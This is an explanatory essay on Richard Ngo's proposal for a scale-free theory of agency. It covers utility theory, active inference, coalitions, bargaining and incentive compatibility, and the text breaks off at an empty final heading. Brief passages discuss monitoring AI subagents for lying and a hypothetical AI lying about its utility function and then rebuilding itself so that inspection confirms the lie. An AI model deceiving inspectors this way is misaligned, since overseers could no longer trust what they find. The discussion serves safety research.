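# Richard Ngo's "Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency"

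## What is a scale-free theory of agency, and why does Ngo want one?

*Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* is an essay that the AI researcher Richard Ngo published in March 2025 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on making AI systems safe. Ngo had recently left OpenAI to do independent research, and the essay describes what he calls his most fundamental project, a single mathematical account of agents that would apply to a person, a firm, and the competing drives inside a person. He warns that the ideas are "half-formed" and that parts of the essay may not make sense yet. He closes by asking for collaborators, especially mathematicians.

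Ngo uses "theory of intelligent agency" to mean one framework that covers both understanding the world and influencing it. He calls a theory scale-free if it stays true when one zooms in on an agent's parts or out to the groups the agent belongs to. His list of levels runs from the subagents within a human mind through individuals, companies and countries to civilizations. The list doesn't include cells, which come up only in a reply to a reader's comment, as an example of how things form clusters and not as agents. Others start at a lower level. Bennett (2024), asking why living things adapt better than AI systems do, uses "scale-free" to describe biology itself, where similar dynamics repeat from cells to organs to organisms to ecosystems.

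Ngo says he would pursue such a theory for its own sake, but he also sees a use for it. Once the mathematics describes how subagents interact, researchers could look for those patterns inside neural networks, work out which subagent is responsible for which behaviour, and monitor the subagents' activity for signs of lying. He imagines the topmost subagents predicting 80% of the variation in an AI's choices and the next layer down predicting 80% of the rest, for a total of 96%. These figures illustrate what he hopes for and are not measurements. One reader expected today's networks to be "kludgy messes" without such neat structure. Another replied that if powerful agents do converge on this structure, traces of it should already be visible.

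### Expected-utility maximization

Two theories already aim at what Ngo wants, and he finds both wanting. The older one, standard in economics and game theory, is expected-utility maximization. Its ideal agent has a probability for each way things might turn out and a number, the utility, for how much it values each outcome. For every option *a* it computes

Σ p(outcome | *a*) × u(outcome),

the average utility weighted by probability, and takes the option with the highest total.

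Ngo grants that this works well for a single choice among fixed options, but he sees problems when agents make many choices over time and learn as they go. One is that the theory keeps p and u entirely separate, whereas real agents build beliefs and goals out of the same concepts, so both change when the concepts change. His earlier post *Coalitional agency* (2024) gives an example. Suppose a medieval believer's highest goal is to get their soul into heaven, but they grow wiser and conclude that neither souls nor heaven exist. An agent with a fixed utility function would have to keep acting for the sake of increasingly contorted hypotheticals in which heaven existed after all. A sensible person would drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive.

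The other complaint is that agents often act on rules of thumb learned by trial and error, before they know why the rules work. An agent doing this looks more like a product of reinforcement learning, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, than like something that chooses by consulting its beliefs and goals. Ngo would happily borrow a theory of deep learning or reinforcement learning to fill the gap, but thinks both fields are too broad to have produced much general theory.

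The first complaint is weaker against more flexible versions of the theory. Readers of the essay pointed to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's formulation, which joins beliefs to goals by assigning probabilities and desirabilities to the same set of events. But it still takes that set as given, and the believer's problem is that the set itself has changed.

### Active inference

The second candidate comes from neuroscience. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, explained it to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He contrasted it with an older picture of perception, in which the brain takes in data from the eyes and processes it, layer by layer, into abstractions. In predictive coding, the brain constantly runs a model of the world and predicts its own input. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and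 only the error travels upward. Ngo's example is a picture that looks like meaningless blotches. If someone is told that the picture makes sense, that expectation keeps flowing down to the layers that detect shapes until they find a dog, and after that the viewer can't unsee it.

Active inference extends the scheme to action. An agent can reduce a prediction error by revising the prediction or by changing the world, so a prediction too rigid to revise works as a goal. Suppose I predict that I will shortly be holding a cup of tea, and my hand is empty. I could give up the prediction. Or my brain could hold the prediction fixed and infer where my muscles are most likely to be next, given that I end up with the cup. Lower layers then fill in the detail, down to individual muscle fibres, and my arm moves.

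An expectation has to be rigid to work as a goal. Kulveit told Filan that, with nothing added, a system that minimizes prediction error would mostly try to make its surroundings predictable. The usual remedy is a "fixed prior", an expectation set by evolution that no evidence can shift. If the body expects to be warm and cannot learn to expect otherwise, cold creates an error that only action can remove. People then learn which actions to expect of themselves. For example, someone who has learned to expect to wear a sweater at ten degrees will go and get one. One of Ngo's readers noticed the awkward consequence that biases and addictions also count as goals, because they are rigid too.

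Kulveit described the predictive account of perception as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but its extension to action as disputed. He compared the state of the mathematics to quantum physics in the 1920s.

Ngo admires active inference, partly because he thinks expected-utility maximization is a special case of it. An active inference agent represents its goals as a probability distribution over outcomes. He says that if we treat the logarithm of each outcome's probability as its utility and ignore the value of information, the agent maximizes expected utility.

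Take the tea again, and let the goal distribution give 0.8 to having tea and 0.2 to having none. With natural logarithms the utilities are −0.22 and −1.61. A plan that brings tea with probability *q* then scores

*q* × (−0.22) + (1 − *q*) × (−1.61),

which rises with *q*, so the agent wants tea as surely as it can get it. The translation also runs the other way. Take any finite utilities, one for each of a finite list of outcomes, exponentiate them and divide by their sum, and a goal distribution comes out.

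The proviso about information is important, however. An active inference agent picks the plan that minimizes expected free energy, which in its standard form is the negative of the score above, minus the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state of the world. The agent therefore values information for its own sake, whereas a utility maximizer seeks it only where knowing more might get it more tea.

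That can change the choice even in this tiny example. If the hidden state fully settles whether there will be tea, the expected information gain equals the entropy of the outcomes, that is, how unsure the agent is about which one it will see. Expected free energy then reduces to the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and its goal distribution:

*q* ln(*q*/0.8) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.2).

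| Chance of tea under the plan | Expected utility (higher is better) | Divergence from the goal distribution (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 90% | −0.36 | 0.04 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 60% | −0.78 | 0.10 |

The utility maximizer chooses the plan in the top row. The agent that keeps the entropy term chooses the third, because it prefers getting tea 80% of the time to getting it every time. So Ngo's claim is correct if the whole information term is dropped, including entropy. Changing the goal distribution from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.99 and 0.01 wouldn't affect the choices of an agent without the entropy term, but it would raise the target of an agent with the term to 99%, so how firmly that agent holds its goal affects what it chooses.

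Active inference already includes the older theory, but Ngo wants to go further because it has no account of goals in conflict. Theorists know how to describe utility maximizers that bargain or play games with each other. As far as Ngo can tell, they do not yet know how to describe goals doing this inside a single active inference agent, though he admits his understanding of the field is incomplete. He thinks this gap matters because the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal. Any goal that can learn from experience will therefore develop ways to avoid or win these conflicts, as seems to happen in human minds.

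It also stops the theory from being scale-free. The parts of an active inference agent only cooperate with each other, while the agent as a whole deals strategically with other agents, so the theory treats one level as special. If we treat a government as the agent instead of a person, strategic behavior between people becomes internal politics, which the theory has no terms to describe.

Commenters disagreed about how wide the gap is. One thought predictive coding explains perception well but doesn't explain well how people set goals, which this commenter believed happens when subagents argue for rival plans. Another replied that such arguments are at least compatible with predictive processing and perhaps follow directly from it. Even if so, Ngo wants a theory of how the subagents argue, which compatibility alone doesn't provide.

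### Agents made of agents

Ngo proposes treating every agent as a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate, each of them a coalition of smaller ones. He calls this coalitional agency and doesn't claim that the core idea is new. Marvin Minsky based his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* on it.

Ngo's own version dates from the 2024 post, where he asked whether the goals of ever more intelligent AIs would shrink into something very simple, such as filling the universe with a tiny pattern that means nothing to humans. He suspected that an AI's existing goals would resist this change. To reason about this, *Coalitional agency* makes three assumptions. The first is that goals behave like subagents that look after their own interests and understand their situation. The second is that the agent also has a higher-order goal of making its goals more systematic, which must bargain with the others.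 The third is that outside incentives strengthen or weaken these goals but do not dominate the agent's behaviour. Ngo uses himself as an example, since as an adult he still honours some wishes of his younger selves. His other example is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

He called all this speculative and vague. He also conceded a point that bears on the later essay, which is that the assumption that subagents understand their situation becomes less plausible at lower levels. The nesting of agents within agents must end somewhere, and near the lowest level, bargaining presumably gives way to some other kind of explanation.

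Kulveit had wanted much the same thing, and late in 2024 he set out conditions for it in *Hierarchical Agency*, a post in the form of a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude. The mathematics must be rich enough to describe real situations, including those where a whole gains agency at its members' expense. Its objects must represent something like beliefs and goals, and they must be of the same type at every level. His example of failure is a formalism in which agents vote and the result is a "contract". A contract is not an agent, so it cannot join a larger coalition, and the theory stops after one step. Active inference appeals to him because it expresses nearly everything as one type of thing, roughly beliefs.

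This requirement is stricter than Ngo's talk of zooming in and out, and it is useful because we can check whether a proposal meets it. Merging utility maximizers into one larger maximizer clearly meets it, though Ngo rejects that approach for other reasons. His own markets, auctions and votes do not obviously meet it, since a voting rule does not have goals just because the voters do.

### Should one theory fit every level?

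Ngo offers little support for scale-freeness in the essay. He strongly expects the eventual theory to reflect the many similarities he sees between the levels, but this is an impression, and several people have given reasons to distrust it.

One commenter's reason was that evolution acts differently on bodies and communities. The subsystems of a body survive or die together, so selection pushes them hard towards cooperation, but members of a community have separate fates, so selection also pushes them to compete. For evolved creatures, then, the individual is a privileged level. The same is true of current language models, because developers mostly train them one at a time, on text by humans who were shaped at the level of the individual. The most ambitious version of *active inference*, which tries to unite the sciences of life and mind under free-energy minimization, has drawn a related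 criticism. The commentary *Life, mind, agency* (2022) finds no convincing account of how minimizing free energy makes an organism fitter.

A short note on the forum LessWrong used selection as a rule of thumb for how widely agents cooperate and how far ahead they plan. Ants of one colony cooperate because selection acts on the colony, and a company can plan ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt it within that time. Its author thought any naive scale-free theory was bound to be incomplete, because this rule cannot explain how millions of humans build a country and fly to the moon. Explaining that requires knowing how minds of a certain intelligence extend their values beyond the group that selection acted on.

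I don't think these arguments are fatal. <br>

Ngo's theory needs the same rules of competition and cooperation to hold at every scale, but the quantities in those rules can vary, including the amount of each. One of those quantities could be how far the parts share a fate, which is almost completely for the organs of a body and only partly for the staff of a firm. The theory would then need a term for this, and the essay doesn't include one.

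Size raises a similar difficulty. The commenter who appealed to evolution also expected communities where everyone knows everyone to work differently from larger ones, which need hierarchies and bureaucracy. The usual figure for that threshold, about 150 people, comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. Yet Dunbar (2012), in *Networking Past and Present*, also reports a pattern that holds on both sides of the threshold. Human groups form layers of about 5, 15, 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 people, each about three times the size of the last. This offers Ngo only weak support, because a constant ratio between group sizes doesn't show whether a group of 15 and a group of 1,500 make decisions in the same way.

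A deeper worry is that "agent" may not name one sort of thing. SJ Beard argued in 2026 that agency is not a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is and not just what interests us. On this view, the concept of agency is useful for summarizing many facts about how a system makes decisions, but it can mislead people who extend it from humans to other systems. The ant colony in *A phylogeny of agents* shows how that could happen. The colony reroutes its foragers when food moves, which looks like pursuit of a goal, and an economist might see a market in it. If observers find the structures they were trained to find, the similarities Ngo sees are weaker evidence than they seem. Biologists have had this argument at the small end of the scale. *Biological agency* rejects as unsupported the claim that all organisms have an agency that neither physiology nor natural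 selection can explain.

One reader replied to Beard that a concept that is useful in science is as natural a kind as most in biology. The reader added that Beard's essay had mainly attacked utility maximization, although there are other accounts of agency, including coalitional agency. Beard accepted that the focus might have been misplaced. Kulveit avoids the problem by borrowing a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under the test, a collective counts as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict its behavior, so a corporation qualifies but a crowd in a shopping mall does not. Ngo could adopt this test without settling what agency really is, but he would then need to compare how well his theory and its rivals predict behavior at each level.

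Agents at one level also don't always add up to an agent at the next. A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* illustrated this with two players who can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. The reviewer counts a choice as intentional if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best option. If both players toss, each toss can be intentional, because each player may believe that the other would exploit any fixed choice. But the pair's joint choice can't be intentional, because two tosses make all four combinations of heads and tails equally likely. Their expected utility is therefore the average of the four, and at least one fixed combination always does as well. By this expected-utility measure, both players are agents but they don't form a coalition. Ngo disputes that a coalition has to meet that standard.

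## Why not treat a group of agents as one larger utility maximizer?

The standard that Ngo disputes, on which a coalition must itself maximize expected utility, rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group ranks lotteries over outcomes as an expected-utility maximizer would, and that the group as a whole does too. The remaining assumption, in its usual modern form, is a Pareto condition. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group, and it is strictly better if some member strictly prefers it. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions,

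*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

give or take a constant that affects no choice. The theorem takes one fixed set of preferences as given, as Weymark (1991) notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, so it gives no guidance on how the weights should change when the members' goals do.

Treating a group as one larger utility maximizer is a serious alternative to Ngo's project. A weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function, so expected-utility maximization would already be scale-free. Ngo has to show that its drawbacks outweigh this advantage.

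*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why the members' utilities are added by comparing two coin tosses. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first toss, heads gives each of them their favourite and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut. Both tosses give each person an even chance of their favourite or a coconut, so the Pareto condition makes the group indifferent between the tosses. If two coconuts count as zero, the value to the group of both people getting their favourites must equal the value of only Ann getting hers plus the value of only Bob getting his. The group's indifference also rules out any concern for equality as such, because the first toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally lucky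 and the second never does.

### Dividing ten cakes

Ngo's main example has two utility maximizers, Alice and Bob, who value cake linearly, so that ten cakes are worth exactly ten times as much as one. Say there are 10 cakes and Alice gets *a* of them. The merged agent maximizes

*w*_A × *a* + *w*_B × (10 − *a*).

With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, the weighted average is 4 + 0.2*a*, where *a* is the number of cakes Alice gets. This is highest when Alice gets everything, so Bob would refuse the merger. Swapping the weights gives everything to Bob, so Alice would refuse. With equal weights, every split scores 5 and the agent is indifferent, so a tiny bribe could get it to give all ten cakes to one of them. Alice and Bob might want their joint agent to value fairness between them, but Ngo sees no way to get that out of a weighted average.

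This problem depends on utility rising linearly with the number of cakes. Suppose instead that utility is the square root of the number of cakes, so each extra cake matters less than the last. With equal weights, giving one person all 10 cakes scores 3.16, an 8–2 split scores 4.24 and a 5–5 split scores 4.47, so the merged agent divides the cakes evenly. Other weights produce other divisions. For example, Bob gets 8 cakes if his weight is twice Alice's.

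Someone with square-root utility would rather have five cakes for certain than toss a coin for ten or none, whereas a linear agent is indifferent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, under Harsanyi's theorem, a group dislikes inequality exactly as much as its members dislike risk. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a forum post defending weighted sums, calls the cake criticism "quite silly" because the criticism applies our intuitions about people with diminishing returns to agents whose returns don't diminish. The post adds that if Alice and Bob do care about fairness, their utility functions should have included it from the start.

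The cake example therefore fails as a general argument. This still leaves open whether Alice and Bob could make fairness a term of their agreement, even though neither of them valued fairness beforehand.

### Fairness and the independence axiom

If Alice's and Bob's utilities are linear in cake, an obvious fair solution is to toss a coin for all ten cakes. But a utility maximizer cannot strictly prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. One reader thought an agent whose utility is the square of its money was a counterexample, because it prefers an even chance of $0 or $2 (average utility 2) to a certain $1 (utility 1). Ngo replied that this agent would prefer a certain $2 to that gamble.

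Behind this lies the independence axiom, one of the axioms from which expected-utility theory follows. Take any lotteries *A*, *B* and *C*, and any probability *p* below 1. The axiom requires that *A* is at least as good as *B* if and only if

*p* chance of *C*, otherwise *A*

is at least as good as

*p* chance of *C*, otherwise *B*.

Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options never changes how they rank against each other. So if *A* and *B* are equally good, replacing *A* with *B* in a coin toss between them doesn't change the toss's value. Since the toss would then always give *B*, a coin toss between *A* and *B* is exactly as good as *B*.

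Scott Garrabrant, an AI researcher whose work Ngo draws on repeatedly, rejects the axiom. In his example, another Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because his preference is stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would love to live there, but Alice would like it no more than Boston. They agree to move to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already gains so much if the offer comes. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their ranking of Atlanta and Boston.

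Garrabrant's couple multiply their expected utilities where Harsanyi's would add them. Some invented utilities that fit the story show the difference:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

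The sum favours Boston both times. The product switches to Atlanta once California is a possibility.

The usual argument against such agents is that someone can drain them of money. When the job offer falls through, a trader could offer to move the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, on the grounds that they prefer Boston. Garrabrant answers that they would decline because they still follow the policy they agreed on when California was possible, and Bob accepts his bad luck as part of that policy. A later forum post, *On The Independence Axiom*, also argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable.

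One of Garrabrant's readers objected that "Atlanta after a failed job offer" should be a separate outcome with its own utility, which would make the couple's preferences satisfy the axiom. Another pointed out that Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, leaving both better off. Garrabrant agreed that if they could make payments at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities, but he had chosen a decision too big for compensation to work well.

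Economists had this dispute long ago. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi with an example that Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* presents using one kidney and two patients. Giving the kidney to the first patient produces utilities of 1 and 0, and giving it to the second produces 0 and 1, so the sum is 1 either way. Tossing a fair coin gives each patient an expected utility of ½, which also sums to 1, so Harsanyi's group is indifferent among the three options. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better because it gives the loser what he called a "fair shake".

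The common reply resembles the one Garrabrant faced. If fairness matters, then "got the kidney through a fair procedure" is a different outcome from "got the kidney", and the theory can give it a higher utility. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see some truth in this but doubt it is enough, because someone still has to explain how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. The reply also weakens the theory it defends, because the axiom rules out very little if an outcome's description can include any fact about how it came about.

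In 1992, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replaced independence with a weaker condition on the group's preferences, while still assuming that each individual maximizes expected utility. The group's welfare function can then include squares and products of individual utilities as well as sums. One example is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂, which equals 1 if either patient is given the kidney outright and 1.25 if a coin toss decides who gets it.

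So other respected scholars share Ngo's view that a reasonable group might not maximize expected utility. But a preference for coin tosses wouldn't hold his coalition together. Segal reports that one of Harsanyi's replies to Diamond was that nobody has to abide by the result of the toss. Ngo has the same worry about Alice and Bob, since whoever loses the toss gains nothing by keeping the bargain.

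### Can utility maximizers merge?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that Ngo had not taken linear agents seriously enough. If Alice values cake linearly, she will accept nothing in half of all possible worlds in return for slightly more than double what she would otherwise get in the other half. Suppose Alice and Bob can make 11 cakes for whichever of them is easier to bake for, or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. If they split their resources equally, Alice gets either 5.5 or 5 cakes, an average of 5.25. If they spend everything on the easier one, she gets either 11 or none, an average of 5.5. The same is true for Bob, so both should agree to the second arrangement. A merged agent that weights them equally is also no longer indifferent about who gets the cake, because it can make more for the easier one.

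Ngo agreed with all of this and said he had phrased the example lazily. His real complaint was that the deal breaks down once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each side has reason to lie about how hard it is to provide it with cake. (Ngo imagines each overstating the difficulty. That might win it a larger weight in the negotiations, but once the weights are fixed, it gains by understating the difficulty instead.) A member who learns it will get no more cake has reason to defect. Outsiders can interfere too. If an ally of Alice offers the coalition cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, Bob's resources may start going to Alice. Ngo takes these problems, which utility theory treats as messy details, as hints that the theory is missing something.

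The commenter cousin_it made a more general case for merging. Two AIs that merge should want a Pareto-optimal result, since otherwise another merger would be better for one and no worse for the other. He argued that every Pareto-optimal merger maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities.

The argument represents each possible joint policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. The Pareto-optimal policies form the upper-right edge of the region these points fill. A lottery between two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so the region is convex if lotteries count as policies. A straight line can therefore pass through any point on that edge with the whole region on or below it. The line's equation is *w*_A*u*_A + *w*_B*u*_B = constant, so no policy has a higher sum with those weights than the policy at that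 point.

For the square-root cakes, the edge is a quarter circle, and the line with equal weights touches it only at the even split. For the linear cakes, the edge is a straight line, so every split ties. In that case, cousin_it would have the AIs merge into an agent that first tosses a coin, weighted as they have agreed, and then maximizes the utility of whichever AI wins. He expected the more complex preferences of realistic agents to produce curved edges, which make the coin unnecessary.

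Lotteries are essential here. *Total utilitarianism is fine* points out that if the edge dips inwards, no weighted sum picks out the points in the dip. If Alice and Bob each valued their cakes at the square of the number they got, an even split of ten cakes would give each of them 25, but for any weights, giving all ten to one of them would score higher. Tossing a coin for all ten gives each an average of 50, so allowing lotteries fills in the dip.

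Shared probabilities are essential too. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's result holds under risk, where the probabilities are given, but does not extend to uncertainty, where they are not. Suppose that linear Alice is 80% sure of rain tomorrow and linear Bob is 80% sure of sunshine. Both would happily bet all ten cakes on the weather, because each expects to win 8. A merged agent with one probability for rain and fixed weights would not favor this bet. If the weights are unequal, it prefers to give all the cakes to one side whatever the weather. If they are equal, it values the reverse bet just as much, even though Alice and Bob each expect only 2 cakes from that one. To prefer the original bet, the group would need weights that change with the weather. This is a gap in cousin_it's argument, though Ngo's reply took another direction.

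Ngo compares merging to a marriage in which each partner takes charge of some decisions. When they have no time to confer, the partners will sometimes work against each other, which is not Pareto-optimal. Letting one partner decide everything, while giving due weight to the other's wishes, would be more efficient. But the other has no reason to trust this arrangement, because a partner with all the power gains nothing by continuing to honour it. Democracies accept the inefficiency of political competition for the same reason. Ngo therefore considers only mergers that the existing agents can build by consulting one another, and he thinks these require a different idea of rationality from Pareto optimality.

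Another commenter replied that AIs might solve the trust problem by building a successor together, an idea credited to Tim Freeman. One AI agrees to be replaced by a new one, and both sides watch the new AI being built to confirm what code it runs. The old AI then hands over its resources and shuts down. Ngo thought this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function, which the two sides could read and merge. If the AI were an uninterpretable neural network, watching it being copied would reveal little about its goals.

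Manipulation is possible even when an AI's utility function is explicit. An AI might demand extra cake, claiming that going without makes it very angry. The claim may start as a lie, but the AI could then have itself rebuilt as an agent that really does get angry, so the inspection would find that the claim is true. The commenter suggested examining how an AI's makers trained it, not just its current goals, and thought a superintelligence could guess another's real utility function fairly well. Ngo doubted this because the intelligence available for deception grows along with the intelligence available for detecting it.

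The exchange ended with the possibility that AIs will learn to let each other inspect their internals on reciprocal terms. If they do, Ngo's argument against merging becomes much weaker, because he thinks merging is hard when outsiders cannot read an agent's goals, and that utility maximizers can be as hard to read as anyone. He already accepts part of this. He regards companies as fairly close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value, and says that this helps them acquire one another.

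### Incentive compatibility

Lying is a problem even when nobody plans to betray anyone. Suppose Alice and Bob again have square-root utilities, and a neutral administrator asks for their utility functions and maximizes the sum. If both are honest, they get 5 cakes each. If Bob reports twice his real utility, the administrator maximizes √*a* + 2√(10 − *a*), and Bob gets 8. The procedure is therefore not incentive-compatible, which would require that each member do best by being honest and following the rules.

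One reader proposed normalizing constants, but putting both reports on a common scale doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the administrator rescales every report to run from 0 for no cake to 1 for all ten. Bob can now claim that fewer than nine cakes are worthless to him and that nine are as good as ten. Giving him nine and Alice one scores 1 for him and 0.32 for her, a total of 1.32. Giving Alice all ten scores a total of 1, so Bob gets nine.

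Ngo therefore argues that agents who cannot guarantee each other's honesty will want to form a coalition with an incentive-compatible decision procedure, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. They would bargain over the procedure rather than over outcomes, because no one can specify in advance what to do in every situation.

In a long comment on the essay, one reader objected that the thesis is empty because of a result in economics called the revelation principle, which badger (2014) explains in *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*. For any procedure in which people scheme, we can build another in which they report their preferences and the procedure carries out the scheming they would have done. Nobody has a reason to lie, and the outcome is the same as before. For example, if every bidder in an auction would offer 90% of what the item is worth to them,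 the new procedure has them report their true valuations, and the highest bidder pays 90% of theirs. Since every procedure has an equivalent that gives people no reason to lie, being incentive-compatible in this sense doesn't distinguish a coalition from a mob.

This is correct as a point about definitions, but it weakens Ngo's argument less than it seems to. Suppose the administrator lets Alice and Bob multiply their stated utility by 1 or 2, according to how much they care. Both will say 2 whatever the truth, so they will get 5 cakes each. In the honest version, the administrator asks the same question but treats every answer as a 2. Bob can safely tell the truth because his answer no longer affects anything. If he does care twice as much as Alice, a sum with the true weights would give him 8 cakes, but neither version can achieve that.

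The principle therefore implies that if a way of sharing things out would reward lies about one's preferences, no procedure can achieve it, however elaborate. badger illustrates this limit with two housemates who are considering a $300 paint job, which each privately values at between $0 and $300. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can get the room painted exactly when it is worth painting, unless it has an outside subsidy or makes someone worse off for taking part. If all values in the range are equally likely, the best workable procedure gets the room painted only when the two values add up to more than $375. Housemates who value the job at $180 and $170 would go without, although a maximizer of their summed utility would have the room painted.

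The equivalent honest mechanism also needs an operator to collect everyone's preferences and act for them, and badger notes that participants may not trust the operator to follow the rules. The operator would have the same unchecked power that Ngo's agents were unwilling to hand over.

The commenter, badger, also objected that Ngo confuses outcomes with mechanisms. badger's point is that markets can maximize a weighted sum of utilities without anyone having to ask people what their utilities are, since market outcomes are Pareto-optimal when there is perfect competition, no transaction costs and no private information. On this view, a group resembles a single agent to the extent that its internal frictions are small. But two parties bargaining in private don't have perfect competition, and private information is exactly what worries Ngo. The objection is stronger for larger groups, where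 badger cites a finding that with six traders on each side of a market, private information wastes less than 1% of the possible gains.

Ngo's case is therefore strongest for small coalitions whose members cannot inspect one another, because they often cannot maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, whether or not that is the right ideal. But rejecting the weighted sum also creates a problem for him, since a coalition that maximized it would have beliefs and goals of its own. As he admits, a decision procedure only turns its members' beliefs and goals into a decision, and he needs a more elaborate procedure before he can call the coalition an agent.

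## How would a coalition of subagents predict, act and settle its values?

Ngo approaches this more elaborate procedure from two starting points. He asks what separate utility maximizers would build together and how an active inference agent could survive conflict among its parts.

On the first path, he lists five simple procedures that he considers incentive-compatible:

- Each subagent has sole charge of one type of decision.
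- A random draw picks which subagent makes each decision.
- The subagents vote between two options.
- One subagent chooses which of the others will decide.
- Different types of decision use different methods.

Each procedure gives the members a kind of control that carries over to problems they did not foresee. The third procedure's limit of two options matters because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, any voting rule that doesn't use chance either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. The last procedure is the least secure, since methods that reward honesty when used alone may stop doing so once members can trade favours between decisions.

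Ngo compares four forms that a merged agent could take:

| Form | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy, with an action for every situation | Pareto-optimal | Doesn't extend to new problems |
| Utility maximizer | Obeys the axioms of utility theory | Inflexible, and members can't build it just by consulting one another |
| Decision procedure | Flexible, and members can build it | Unstable when members act strategically, and hard to reason about |
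| Incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, buildable and stable when members act strategically | Hard to design or reason about |

### Cut and choose

Ngo's main example for the last row is dividing a cake by having one person cut it and the other choose a piece. If the cutter makes two pieces they value equally, each person gets what they consider at least half the cake. However, this method doesn't always reward honesty.

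Suppose Alice cuts a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Bob chooses a piece. Alice likes both flavors equally, and Bob cares only about chocolate. If Alice knows nothing about Bob's tastes, her safest option is to cut two pieces that she values equally. If she knows his tastes, she can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake.

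Bob can cheat too. If he has convinced Alice that he only likes vanilla, she will put slightly more than half the vanilla in one piece and all the chocolate in the other, which he will then take. The method therefore works best between people who know little about each other. This is awkward for a theory of minds, because Ngo told one reader that subagents share many facts and experiences. He doesn't expect to find equally neat procedures for every problem.

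### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo's agents bargain over procedures because an agreement on outcomes would need a clause for every possible situation. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the future are enough to produce more than a million situations.

To choose among procedures, Ngo suggests using the existing theory of bargaining. Its best-known answer, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the option that maximizes

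(*u*_A − *d*_A) × (*u*_B − *d*_B),

where *d* is what each side would get if the talks failed. Say Alice and Bob would each get 2 without a deal. Letting Alice decide everything gives them 10 and 2, so the product is 0. Tossing a coin for each decision gives 6 and 6, for a product of 16. Letting each decide the matters they care about most gives 8 and 7, for a product of 30, so they adopt that.

A member gains nothing here by doubling its stated utilities, because that doubles every product and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. But a member can still gain by lying about its fallback or how much it values some options relative to others.

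Ngo says he doesn't know of much work on bargaining over procedures. Roger Myerson's *Incentive compatibility and the bargaining problem* (1979) made a start. It considers only procedures under which each member does best by being honest if the others are, and applies a version of the Nash solution to the payoffs those procedures can achieve. But Myerson assumes a known set of options, whereas the members of Ngo's coalition face decisions they can't yet describe. Ngo leaves open whether some classes of procedure make it especially easy to find one near the bargaining optimum.

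He also mentions a newer solution, ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction"), which aims to make threats unprofitable. Suppose Bob can take $40 for himself and leave Alice with nothing, or act so that they get $30 each. Alice can only pay him. Under ROSE, she pays him $10 to choose the second action, so he ends up with $40 and she ends up with $20. If Bob also had a third action that earned him nothing and cost Alice $50, he would still get $40 under ROSE. Under the CoCo value, an older solution that starts from mutual threats, the third action would raise his share from $50 to $55.

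If both players can act, ROSE averages over who goes first. The first player gains as much as it can while giving the other the least that will secure its help, and the second takes any remaining gains. ROSE's inventor admitted that some threats still benefit the player who makes them, such as threatening to spoil only moves that would favour the opponent. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions.

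Ngo sees a "tantalizing hint" in the fact that ROSE, like Garrabrant, abandons the independence axiom. He was more careful in his earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, where he wrote that ROSE rejects action monotonicity, the principle that having more actions available never leaves a player worse off, and called this only "somewhat analogous" to independence. Independence is about lotteries, not available actions, and ROSE's players still average over lotteries in the ordinary way. There may be a deeper connection, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence for one.

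### Markets for predictions

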